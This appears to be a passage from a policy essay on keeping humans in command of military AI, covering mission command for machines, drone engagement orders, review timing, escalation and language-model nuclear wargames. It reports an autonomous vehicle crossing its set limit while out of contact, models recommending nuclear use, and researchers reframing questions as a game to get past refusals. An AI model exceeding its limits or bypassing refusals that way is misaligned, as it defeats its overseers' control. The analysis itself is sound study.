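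*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently, basing it on mission command. The commander gives the machine an intent, and the machine works out the method within bounds that engineers have tested and certified. The machine could also divide the task and delegate parts of it to other machines.

They object to meaningful human *control* because they take it to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. The operator needs a steady flow of information, time to understand it and a way to step in. In their view, this assumes a fairly simple machine and an operator who micromanages it. They find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to what an operator can follow. A permanent radio link also gives the enemy something to jam. Armed forces assign responsibility through command, so a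 colonel answers for a battalion without steering each soldier.

This is a fair criticism of the demand that a person decide on each attack near the time it happens. It applies less to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, because a machine could meet their tracking and tracing conditions without continuous supervision.

Hepworth and colleagues then consider which principles of mission command a machine can meet. They start from an assessment by the security scholar Robert Bunker in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020). Bunker was cautious. According to AUSA, which published the paper, he wrote that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic than he is about four of the six principles they compare.

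| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but it cannot trust the commander |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | A machine can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent gives the machine goals and constraints |
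| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders state the result and leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | A machine can combine approved actions to solve a local problem |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | A machine can estimate and compare risks |

The table is more useful as a list of what engineers would have to build than as a finding about existing machines. Hepworth and colleagues base the four upgrades on recent advances in AI, their reading of the literature and a fictional story. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured, formalised or defined a machine's side of shared understanding. Their "yes" for risk acceptance is doubtful because software can estimate the chance of losing a vehicle, but someone has to decide that the mission is worth the loss. In their story, the commander makes that decision.

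In the story, an uncrewed ground vehicle evacuates a wounded soldier because enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander gives the vehicle a spoken order, and it offers three routes: one fast and exposed, one slow and well hidden, and one in between. The commander picks the middle route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if it becomes too exposed, and send a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

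On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down. Slowing down adds 2 to 3 per cent, so the vehicle carries on and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to consult the commander, but the message fails because the vehicle is in a communications dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about this partway through the detour and approves.

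Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working as it should, and a human driver who did the same would probably earn praise. But the vehicle exceeded its limit just when nobody could check its decision. The worst likely result was a late or damaged ambulance, whereas a weapon that relaxed a limit might kill the wrong people. The story leaves out how the software would distinguish a limit it may relax from one it must never cross. Someone would have to mark in the order which limits are absolute.

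Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, applies mission command to a hobby network of AI agents that searches for cheap computer hardware. Nichols wants the Pentagon to treat agents as subordinates that must qualify for particular tasks, with human commanders owning every authority and risk. Qualifying agents by task is sensible. In results from the evaluation group METR that Nichols cites, the model Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Hepworth and colleagues suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank, but a sergeant's rank implies a minimum of basic skills, which a commander could not safely assume in a machine with such uneven results.

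The US Navy is considering how to fit robotic systems into its command structure. Its chief, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said in February 2026 that a strike group might have a separate commander for them, but "we're not there yet" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Pentagon's innovation unit wants software that would accept plain-language orders for groups of unmanned craft, covering "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", according to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*.

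### Three proposals on where the human stands

Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, published three versions of this approach between April and August 2026, the last co-written with John Murray. They do not write on the university's behalf. The versions differ on whether a person must still decide at the moment of attack.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) divides AI systems into five levels. At level 1, software gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person checks them and decides. At level 2, it also ranks the options, so the person should question its assumptions. At level 3, systems carry out limited tasks while a person supervises and reviews them at fixed points. At level 4, they select and execute actions within defined missions, and people exercise authority by designing and authorising them. At level 5, they adapt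 across complex environments, and people rely on testing before deployment and on limits in doctrine. Commanders would choose a level to suit the mission and its risks.

*Synthesized Command & Control*, their second proposal, published in Breaking Defense in May, calls the standard answer, human approval before any lethal force, "as obvious as it is wrong". It argues that by the time a person is asked to approve, software has already narrowed their choices. It proposes instead to translate the commander's intent into constraints and weightings that govern everything the software does.

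They describe this with an idea from signal processing. A(f) stands for the machine's behaviour before filtering, sorted by how quickly its parts change. The slow parts include the commander's intent and long-term goals, and the fast parts are reactions to local events. W(f) is a filter, like the equaliser on a stereo, and S(f) is the behaviour that results. In the usual notation for a filter, S(f) = W(f) × A(f). If W is 1 for the slow parts and 0.2 for the fast ones, the machine follows the commander's intent and long-term goals at full strength but reacts to sudden changes at a fifth of the strength.

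The idea needs more work before anyone could build it. The article's text defines S(f) as the machine's behaviour, but a caption defines it as "supervisory constraints", and there is no example of a mission. Weightings are also a poor way to express some legal duties. If sparing a soldier who surrenders were one weight among several, a valuable enough target could outweigh it. Such duties would have to be fixed constraints, and the article doesn't separate them from the duties that could be weights.

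Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, would have a person oversee the decision cycle. Machines observe, interpret what they find and act within a human commander's intent and engagement criteria, but a person still decides whether to use force. They say that delegating this decision would sacrifice accountability, a trade-off they consider unacceptable.

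| Proposal | What the person does | When | What stops the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels (April) | Reviews and decides at the lower levels, designs and authorises at the higher ones | During the operation at levels 1 to 3, mostly before it at levels 4 and 5 | Mandatory human checkpoints when risk rises, and limits in its design |
| Synthesized Command and Control (May) | Sets constraints, weightings and the conditions for changing them | Mostly before the operation | The limits in its software |
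| Human above the cycle (August) | Sets intent and engagement criteria, and decides on force | Throughout, and at the moment of decision | It has to wait for the human decision |

A commander could combine the two proposals by shaping the software early and also approving each attack, but could not give that approval if the enemy jammed the link. The machine would then have to hold its fire under the August proposal, but could continue within its limits under the May one. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, another article from the university's research institute, INSS, calls for automatic mission cut-offs and for warnings early enough for a person to respond, though only the cut-offs would still help a unit that nobody can reach.

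### Confirmation briefs and back briefs

Armies check that subordinates have understood their orders. In a confirmation brief, American subordinates restate the mission and set out their main tasks and how they will coordinate with other units. Their back brief covers routes, formations, timings, risks and any extra resources they need. Madison and colleagues give Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003 as an example of what can happen without these briefs. Scattered American units relied on radio instead of briefing each other face to face, and in the confusion an A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit.

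The vehicle in the evacuation story gives a simple back brief when it repeats its mission, route and main limits. This would not be enough for a weapon, because a language model can paraphrase an order perfectly while the software that controls the weapon does something else. Whether machines follow intent under test is a separate question.

A better equivalent of a back brief would be a rehearsal in simulation, in which the commander watches what the machine does under the order as the facts change. Devitt proposes slowing down very fast systems in simulation so that people can work through each decision, and speeding up slow ones, such as underwater surveillance craft, so that people don't lose interest. Lawyers, engineers and experienced operators would take part. The machine's confirmation brief should also list the parts of the order it cannot check. Just as a lieutenant might object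 that one platoon can't watch two bridges, a drone team should report that its cameras can't pick out a medical emblem at night.

### An order for a drone team

Suppose a brigade commander has eight attack drones, which a lieutenant supervises by radio, and gives this intent: "Keep enemy tanks from crossing the ford until 06:00 so that the division can withdraw. Do not endanger people leaving the village." The drones need more specific instructions. The numbers below are invented, but an order would need to set values of this kind in advance.

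| Part of the order | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Area | A box of 3 by 2 kilometres around the ford, without the village or the road out of it |
| Time | 02:00 to 06:00 |
| Target type | Tanks and bridge-laying vehicles that are moving towards the ford, if two kinds of sensor agree |
| Civilian-harm threshold | No strike if the drones detect a person on foot or any other kind of vehicle within 150 metres of the target, or cannot see that far |
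| Reporting back | After each strike. Hold fire and ask before a fourth strike, or if a target stops, turns back, or shows a flag or medical emblem |
| Expiry | At 06:00 or 20 minutes after losing contact, whichever comes first. The drones then return, and only the commander can renew their authority |

This is pre-delegated authority in a form that a machine could follow. The threshold is zero, so the drones never have to weigh a tank against a civilian. The commander keeps that judgement and accepts that some tanks will get through. The sensors can still fail to detect people who are there, and if they miss one person in twenty, the commander has accepted that error rate as well.

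The order also fits a requirement in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* that autonomous weapons complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must break off or get further input from an operator, and without a radio link it can only break off.

A tank stops short of the ford, and its crew climb out with their hands up. The drones hold fire because the tank has stopped and there are people beside it. This is the right result, even though the drones have not recognised a surrender. But if the crew stay inside a moving tank and tie a white cloth to the antenna, the drones will hold fire only if a camera detects the cloth in the dark. The enemy can also exploit the rule by having a soldier walk beside every tank. To prevent that, the commander would have to allow strikes near people on foot. The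 drones would then need to tell soldiers from villagers, and soldiers who are fighting from those who are surrendering, which the original order was written to avoid.

Ambulances aren't on the target list, and the drones may not strike a tank while an ambulance is within 150 metres. But if a drone takes 12 seconds to dive, an ambulance travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 200 metres in that time, so it could be outside the limit when the dive starts and beside the tank when the drone hits. The order therefore needs either a larger radius, or a final check and a safe place for the drone to divert to. A drone could also mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, because some armies build both on the same chassis and mud can hide an emblem. Leaving troop carriers off the target list reduces this risk but lets enemy infantry through.

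Suppose a team of drones loses its link to the commander at 03:10, and a ceasefire begins at 03:15. If the drones' authority lasts until 03:30, they could go on attacking for 15 minutes into the ceasefire. If it expired five minutes after the link failed, they would stop in time, but the enemy could then send them home on any night by jamming the link for five minutes. A longer expiry protects against jamming but lets the drones act for longer on orders that may be out of date. No expiry time removes both risks, so the commander has to decide which is worse.

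A human platoon without a radio wouldn't know about the ceasefire either, but its lieutenant might notice that the enemy guns had gone quiet and that tank crews were standing around smoking, and decide to wait. This may be why armed forces sometimes give people more authority when they lose contact, as the Air Force does with its conditional authority. The drone order instead reduces the drones' authority when they lose contact. Drones are less likely to detect that the reasons for an order have gone, so in this respect a commander should not treat them like distant subordinates.

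### Judgement before the facts are known

The main objection to overseeing through orders and limits set in advance is that commanders must make judgements before they know the facts. A commander writing an order cannot know whether an ambulance will be on the road or whether someone will surrender. Annett and Giordano accept part of this objection, writing that the main change as autonomy increases is "the loss of deliberation at the point of action".

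The medical model for Devitt's advance control directives gives reason for caution. They are named after advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. These have helped some people, including dementia patients, but Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and even good conversations with doctors can't cover every combination of illness and treatment. In war, an enemy is also trying to mislead. In one of Devitt's examples, a sensor reports with 95 per cent confidence that it has found a truck, when the enemy has set out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The two kinds of directive also differ morally, because patients decide about their own bodies, while a commander's order puts at risk other people who have had no say in it.

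Devitt replies that careful reasoning can't be hurried, whatever the rules require. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is closer to the facts but can hardly think about them, whereas a commander can spend days working through an order with lawyers, engineers and simulations. Investigators can also examine the order if something goes wrong. But the commander must have the relevant information. In Devitt's view, someone who signs after an incomplete briefing has not made a free decision and cannot bear moral responsibility for it. Leaders above the commander would need to understand the main decision points in the directive and accept ultimate responsibility.

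Devitt also argues that machines are easier to plan for than patients, because patients may change their minds about what was agreed, while commanders can restrict machines to functions whose behaviour people can foresee. But the vehicle in the evacuation story went beyond its agreed limit when the situation changed, and Hepworth and colleagues counted that as good initiative. Supporters of meaningful human command can't fully claim both predictability and initiative. A machine that always keeps to its order is predictable but will follow a bad order, and one that adapts may cross a limit that the commander meant to be absolute.

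The reply is convincing where the relevant facts change slowly or sensors can measure them well, as with missiles over open sea. It is much less convincing at the ford, where the order protects people mainly by making the drones hold fire whenever the scene becomes complicated. A commander who has just watched three tanks cross because the drones held fire for someone walking beside them will want to loosen that rule.

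## The case for matching machine speed, and the case for slowing down

Much of the pressure to take people out of decisions comes from reacting to an opponent, as when a commander loosens the rules because enemy tanks are crossing a ford. If the enemy's machines act without waiting for human review, an army that waits may lose before its officers finish reviewing. Some writers conclude that human review must be reduced, and removed entirely where seconds decide the outcome. Others answer that armed forces choose their own tempo and should fight no faster than people can oversee. Which view is right depends largely on how long a review takes compared with the other steps before a weapon hits.

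### The argument from an opponent's speed

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, argues for speed. It says AI can cut the time needed to observe and understand a situation to almost nothing, but the decision cycle runs at "augmented human speed" while a person still decides. An opponent whose machines also made the decision would act orders of magnitude faster. The article argues that full human control against such an opponent "guarantees we lose before we can control anything".

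The case for matching machine speed depends on four premises. Acting faster must decide the fight, or at least bring a large advantage. Human review must be the slowest step, because removing it would otherwise save little time. The opponent must be willing to do without review. And a slower force must lose more through delay than it gains by having reviewers catch mistakes.

The article's best evidence comes from cyber defence. It cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026, and the tracker projected one minute by 2028. AI tools now find flaws and write patches, but a person usually reviews each patch before it is used. The Zero Day Clock figures measure how fast attackers are, not how much this review delays defenders.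 Skipping a half-hour review saves defenders 2 per cent of the available time if an attack takes a day to arrive, but they have to skip it if the attack takes a minute. Defenders can also usually undo a bad patch, and the article calls for different rules for irreversible actions.

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that acting at AI's tempo brings more advantage than keeping to the slow pace at which international norms develop. Annett would still have a person approve decisions that commit a force or risk escalation, and supervise machines where tempo matters more.

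The premise about the opponent has the least evidence. The Cipher Brief article asserts that adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, but its only claim about their use of human review is that they "may not accept the same ceiling". It gives no example of an adversary that has removed review from its attacks. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that armed forces absorb AI slowly because they have to fit it into training, doctrine and routines. An opponent may also want to keep its own people involved, for example to avoid shooting down its own aircraft.

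Even without a fast opponent, some reviews are not worth the delay. A reviewer who repeats the software's analysis uses up the time the software saved, and one who can't check the analysis may only be signing off on it. The article compares this with Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who entered changes to US government cloud systems on behalf of cheaper engineers in China and often didn't understand what they were approving. The article argues that where review has become a formality, armed forces should either make it genuine, by slowing the system or narrowing its task, or admit that the machine makes the decisions and design controls for that.

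### The argument for a chosen tempo

Advocates of a slower tempo argue that how quickly a force must act depends on its own earlier choices as well as on the enemy. A force with forty aircraft parked in the open, within range of enemy missiles, has to launch them within minutes of a warning or risk losing them all. If the same aircraft stood in shelters on ten airfields, their commander could wait to find out whether the warning was real, even though the missiles would be just as fast. Governments make many choices that affect such deadlines when they buy weapons, position forces and write orders.

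On this view, a force should be designed to act no faster than people can understand and correct what it does. The ICRC's "tactical patience" applies the same idea within a single operation. A force that acts faster than its leaders can follow may win engagements and still destroy something its government had hoped to bargain over. Speed also does little for a force that has misread the battle, as Boyd recognised.

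A high tempo also leaves less time to learn from mistakes. If one strike in fifty hits the wrong people, a force that carries out ten strikes a day will make that mistake about once every five days, and can look for the cause before the next one. A force that carries out a thousand strikes a day will make it about twenty times a day.

The case for slowing down is weakest when an attack is already under way. A ship's captain cannot slow an incoming missile, and a small country with enemy artillery on its border may have nowhere to disperse its forces. A state that slows down alone may also give the initiative to one that doesn't. The case is therefore stronger for a force with good defences, or when both sides slow down.

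### How much time a review costs

Human review delays an attack only when nothing else is holding it up. The time available ends when the force loses its chance to act. The examples below use invented round numbers to show the arithmetic.

| Example | Time available | Sensing and identification | Movement and weapon flight | Human review | Delay that review adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile heading for a ship | 23 seconds | 10 seconds | 8 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds, which is 5 too many |
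| Mobile launcher, aircraft 150 km away | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | None, if officers review during the flight |
| Mobile launcher, armed drone overhead | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 minutes, more than half the total |
| Strike planned for tomorrow | A day | Hours | Hours | 1 hour | None, if officers review while crews prepare |
| Decision to widen a war | Days or weeks | Days | Hours or days | Days | The deliberation is the decision |

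The missile in the first row flies just above the waves at 900 metres a second, and the ship's radar first detects it about 26 kilometres away. The ship has to destroy it at least 5 kilometres out, so ten seconds of review would make the interceptor late. A missile a third as fast would leave about 50 seconds for the decision, which may be enough for a trained officer. But if ten of these slower missiles arrived together and the officer had to approve each shot, he or she would have about 5 seconds for each. Forty drones detected 4 kilometres away and flying at 40 metres a second would arrive in 100 seconds, which leaves 2.5 seconds per drone.

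The advocates of speed are right about this kind of defence, even if the opponent makes decisions slowly, because a missile arrives just as fast however long the decision to fire it took. A person can still exercise judgement by approving fire at the whole swarm, or by setting the conditions for automatic fire beforehand, as captains do with Aegis.

Strikes on moving targets are harder to classify. Suppose a missile launcher will drive back under cover 15 minutes after a sensor spots it. If the aircraft sets off after the review, its bomb lands after 16 minutes, one minute too late. If it sets off during the review, the bomb lands after 13 minutes, and the officers finish seven minutes before the aircraft arrives. The order to fly towards the launcher commits the commander to very little, because the pilot can turn back. Basing the aircraft 45 kilometres closer would save as much time as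 removing the review.

When an armed drone is already overhead, review is the slowest step, because the drone needs only 12 seconds to dive. The argument for removing review will therefore get stronger as armies keep more drones in the air. It also depends on the opponent. If two drone teams are hunting each other, the one that waits three minutes for approval will probably lose to the one that doesn't.

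Whether to remove the review still depends on how many mistakes it prevents. Suppose that 2 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, and that reviewing all 100 prevents one wrongful strike but lets five launchers escape. That may be a bad trade if the launchers are about to fire at a city, and a good one if they are empty and the wrongful strike would have hit an apartment block. The Cipher Brief article reports that the errors reviewers catch are becoming rarer, but it gives no rates, and without them nobody can make this comparison for a real system.

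For planned strikes, the difficulty is the number of targets. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes 167 hours of officers' time. Finishing in a day would require seven officers on duty around the clock, or 21 in eight-hour shifts, which is about as many people as the whole Maven targeting cell in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises. An army could provide that many officers, but it would lose part of the staff saving that made the software attractive. There is also a limit to how many reviews people can do well, and adding staff helps only if each officer has time to look properly.

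Other permissions can take longer than human review of the target. A strike may need airspace clear of friendly aircraft, consent from a country the strike aircraft will cross, or approval from a distant headquarters. Most of these delays would remain even if software made the targeting decision, unless the force removed those checks too.

Decisions about escalation usually leave the most time. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some nuclear scenarios but only minutes under launch-on-warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. When leaders have days or weeks, deciding faster brings too little advantage to justify cutting deliberation short. Under launch-on-warning, every minute matters, but acting on a false warning could start a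 nuclear war.

### Fast systems that react to each other

The time comparison treats each decision separately, but two fast forces also react to each other. In a crisis in a narrow strait, for example, one side's software might detect missile boats leaving port, move its own launchers forward and switch on their targeting radars. The other side's software might then classify the radars as preparation for an attack and send up armed drones. Each response would make sense as a precaution, and neither system would have malfunctioned.

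If every reaction takes ten seconds, the two systems react 60 times in ten minutes. If a leader spends those ten minutes consulting advisers and then offers to recall the boats, the offer responds to a situation that no longer exists. A leader might also interpret a ship's failure to return fire as a signal of restraint, while targeting software might detect only a ship that is still in range.

A Taiwan crisis game from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, illustrated this fear. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) reports that congressional staffers and China specialists played the game, and that an AI-enabled defensive system made the crisis escalate out of control. A single game with a prepared scenario can show how such a crisis might unfold, but not how likely it is.

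In *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS is less alarmed. It does not expect the balance of AI capabilities to change how much risk of escalation leaders perceive. This would be little comfort if the systems left leaders less time to correct a mistake, because leaders who felt no extra danger would have no reason to be more careful. CSIS worries more about what states will attack. A state that fears its opponent's algorithms will want to disable the networks they run on, but blinding the opponent completely could set off something like the Soviet "dead hand", a fast, automated system for launching nuclear weapons.

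### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Most of the recent experiments put language models in the place of national leaders or their advisers. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

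Payne (2026) ran longer games in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that side knew it was accidental.

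Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated a lesser choice. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves. No model ever made a concession, though the options ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

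GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its share of wins rose from none in the open-ended games to 75 per cent in those with deadlines, so within the rules of the game, escalating before time ran out helped it win. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed from the open-ended ones in other ways, and each of these percentages comes from a handful of games.

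These results partly support the escalation argument. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and an opponent could not tell them from deliberate attacks. But fast reactions didn't cause the escalation. The models had no time limit and escalated even though they assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move before every turn, so extra time helps only if the decision-maker is looking for a way to end the crisis.

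In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which models gave advice instead of playing. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country asking for advice, put every prompt to each model five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

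The answers were also inconsistent, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An officer who acted on the first answer could easily have received different advice by asking again, and an officer in a hurry is less likely to ask twice. The benchmark used multiple-choice questions with no correct answers, so it measures how much the advice varies and not whether it is good.

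Small changes to a prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models, prompted in different languages, played a country with nuclear weapons against one without them. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The rules favoured a launch, which destroyed the opponent and won the game. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike, so the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. The results may therefore overstate how readily these models would recommend a strike if asked directly, but they also suggest that reframing a question can get past a refusal.

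These simulations don't predict how real leaders would behave. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract games between models offer limited insight into real escalation, and it uses detailed scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, to explore rather than predict. An article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames matter because their human players bring professional beliefs and tolerances for risk that they might never mention in an interview. The simulations are better evidence against letting a language model make or strongly shape a nuclear decision than they are evidence about wars between fast targeting systems.

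### Ways to buy time

If leaders need more time than the fight allows, they can try to reduce what they would lose by waiting, most directly through defences. A ship that can shoot down the first ten missiles gives its government time to find out who fired them and why. The defence itself may have to be automatic, but automating it can give leaders more time for other decisions. Such a defence works only while the interceptors last, and an opponent may worry that a well-defended force is preparing to attack.

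Dispersal makes each loss smaller. A commander with aircraft on ten airfields can lose one airfield and still have a force to use the next day, so there is less reason to strike first. But scattered units are harder to supply and oversee, which is another reason to delegate authority in advance.

A force loses less by holding fire when no crew is at risk. It can let an enemy shoot down an uncrewed aircraft without firing back, or move a threatened launcher instead of using it. This advantage disappears if the enemy is about to hit a city or break through a line, and units may find an order to hold fire hard to accept while they are taking losses.

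Orders can require software to pause at set thresholds. The software could defend a force without interruption but would need a new human order before attacking across a border, striking a command network that might also control nuclear weapons, or responding to an opponent's move for a fourth time. In the strait, where one side or the other reacts every ten seconds, a limit of three reactions per side would stop the exchange after a minute.

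If only one side had to pause at a set threshold, the other could attack during the pause. Pausing only offensive action would reduce this danger, because the force could still shoot down whatever came towards it. Keeping the threshold secret would also help, but an opponent who doesn't know about a pause may not recognise it as restraint.

The two sides also need a way to talk during a pause. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Their proposals included putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping consequential cyberattacks under human control, and creating a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The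 Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could help leaders call off a mistaken response if the machines pause long enough for them to use it.

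### American and Chinese statements on nuclear use

Washington and Beijing both say they will not let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France agreed on the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches in a 2022 statement, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a similar principle in Lima on 16 November 2024 (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces their agreement to five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have now made some statement of this kind.

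By the American account, Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describing the understanding in two ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's automatic missile defence might break the first rule, while the second would allow machines to select every target once a person had started the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

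Governments have disavowed letting AI make nuclear launch decisions, but only in political statements. Perry World House points out that they have found this fairly easy but have made no formal commitments to renounce the practice. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The statements also differ in how much of the decision they cover. The 2024 principle, as summarised in The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026), covers decisions to use nuclear weapons. An earlier American proposal for human control, which Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported from a conference in The Hague, covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" those decisions. Arms Control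 Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that the humans in the nuclear loop have historically included people who verify and analyse the warning information as well as a leader who decides. A government could keep the narrower promise while software assessed the warning and ranked the responses, and a president with a few minutes to decide would have little chance to question the assessment or the ranking.

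## Does AI move decisions up to senior leaders or down to units?

The debate about human control focuses more on when a person should decide than on which person should. A general in a headquarters, a captain with a radio and a lieutenant supervising drones all know different things, and AI could move decisions towards any of them. It lets a headquarters see more of the fighting and process more information about it, so senior leaders can step in more easily. It also gives small units analysis that once needed a large staff, which makes it easier to let them decide for themselves.

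### Pressure in both directions

A general who can watch a firefight live may be tempted to give orders. Galey (2026) calls this a "persistent temptation to translate awareness into intervention" in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, a paper for the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank. Galey, a US Air Force major, thinks the service got used to central decisions during decades of counter-insurgency, when its enemies could do little to disrupt its communications links, and that leaders came to feel obliged to make any decision they could observe. A paper summarised in Air University's *Mission Command* warns that once every level of command has the same live picture, armed forces may sacrifice mission command on the "altar of speed and efficiency".

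Some of the technology also favours centralisation. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* points out that the most powerful models need large server farms, which suit a central hub with many users. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told the outlet that missiles and cyberattacks launched thousands of miles apart can converge on one target only if someone at a high level coordinates them.

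But large headquarters are easy to find and hit. Kott said that a command post of a hundred people in tents survives for minutes on the Ukrainian front. Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI suggested that forward command posts could use AI to plan complex operations without a large staff. Software can track supplies, schedule convoys and draft orders, and some of it now runs on equipment that fits in a backpack. The analytics company Royce GEO has tested a slimmed-down object-recognition program on portable computers that download satellite images through Starlink. Receiving those images used to require a 160-pound antenna and three people to carry it.

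Whether AI moves decisions up or down therefore depends partly on what armed forces buy. Nichols, who runs AI agents on consumer graphics cards and small desktop computers, argues that the Pentagon's reliance on large commercial models pushes it towards centralisation. A unit that depends on a distant data centre can lose its AI if the enemy cuts the link or the vendor and the government have a dispute, while a unit with its own smaller model can keep working.

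### What headquarters cannot know

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND Corporation study from January 2026, gives a reason to think that delegation will survive. Burdette and colleagues (2026) ask how AI could affect whether large numbers beat better equipment, whether forces can hide from an enemy looking for them, whether command works better from the centre or from below, and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace. They recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI to support "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

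ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports the RAND researchers' view that forward units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't. AI helps both make better use of what they know, but it doesn't remove that difference. The researchers therefore expect neither a single AI commanding everything nor swarms that decide everything for themselves.

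This argument depends on what limits a headquarters. More computing helps generals centralise if they cannot read reports fast enough, but it helps much less if the reports lack the relevant facts. The RAND researchers also expect AI to make hiding easier through "fog of war machines", their term for software that could coordinate decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. They add that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Approximate methods often work well on ordinary cases, which makes this a smaller obstacle, but an enemy with cheap decoys can try to create difficult ones.

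The RAND argument is least convincing when communications are good. Suppose a company holds a village, and brigade headquarters can see through every soldier's camera. Headquarters has most of the facts it needs to decide whether to hit a missile launcher in an open field. But it lacks information that cameras don't record, such as which platoon is close to exhaustion or why the market is empty today. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, describes knowledge in combat units as spread across people, tools and their surroundings. An article in War on the Rocks adds that rehearsals and shared training produce tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and depends on context. A company commander may not realise that the empty market matters until something else changes, and so may never report it.

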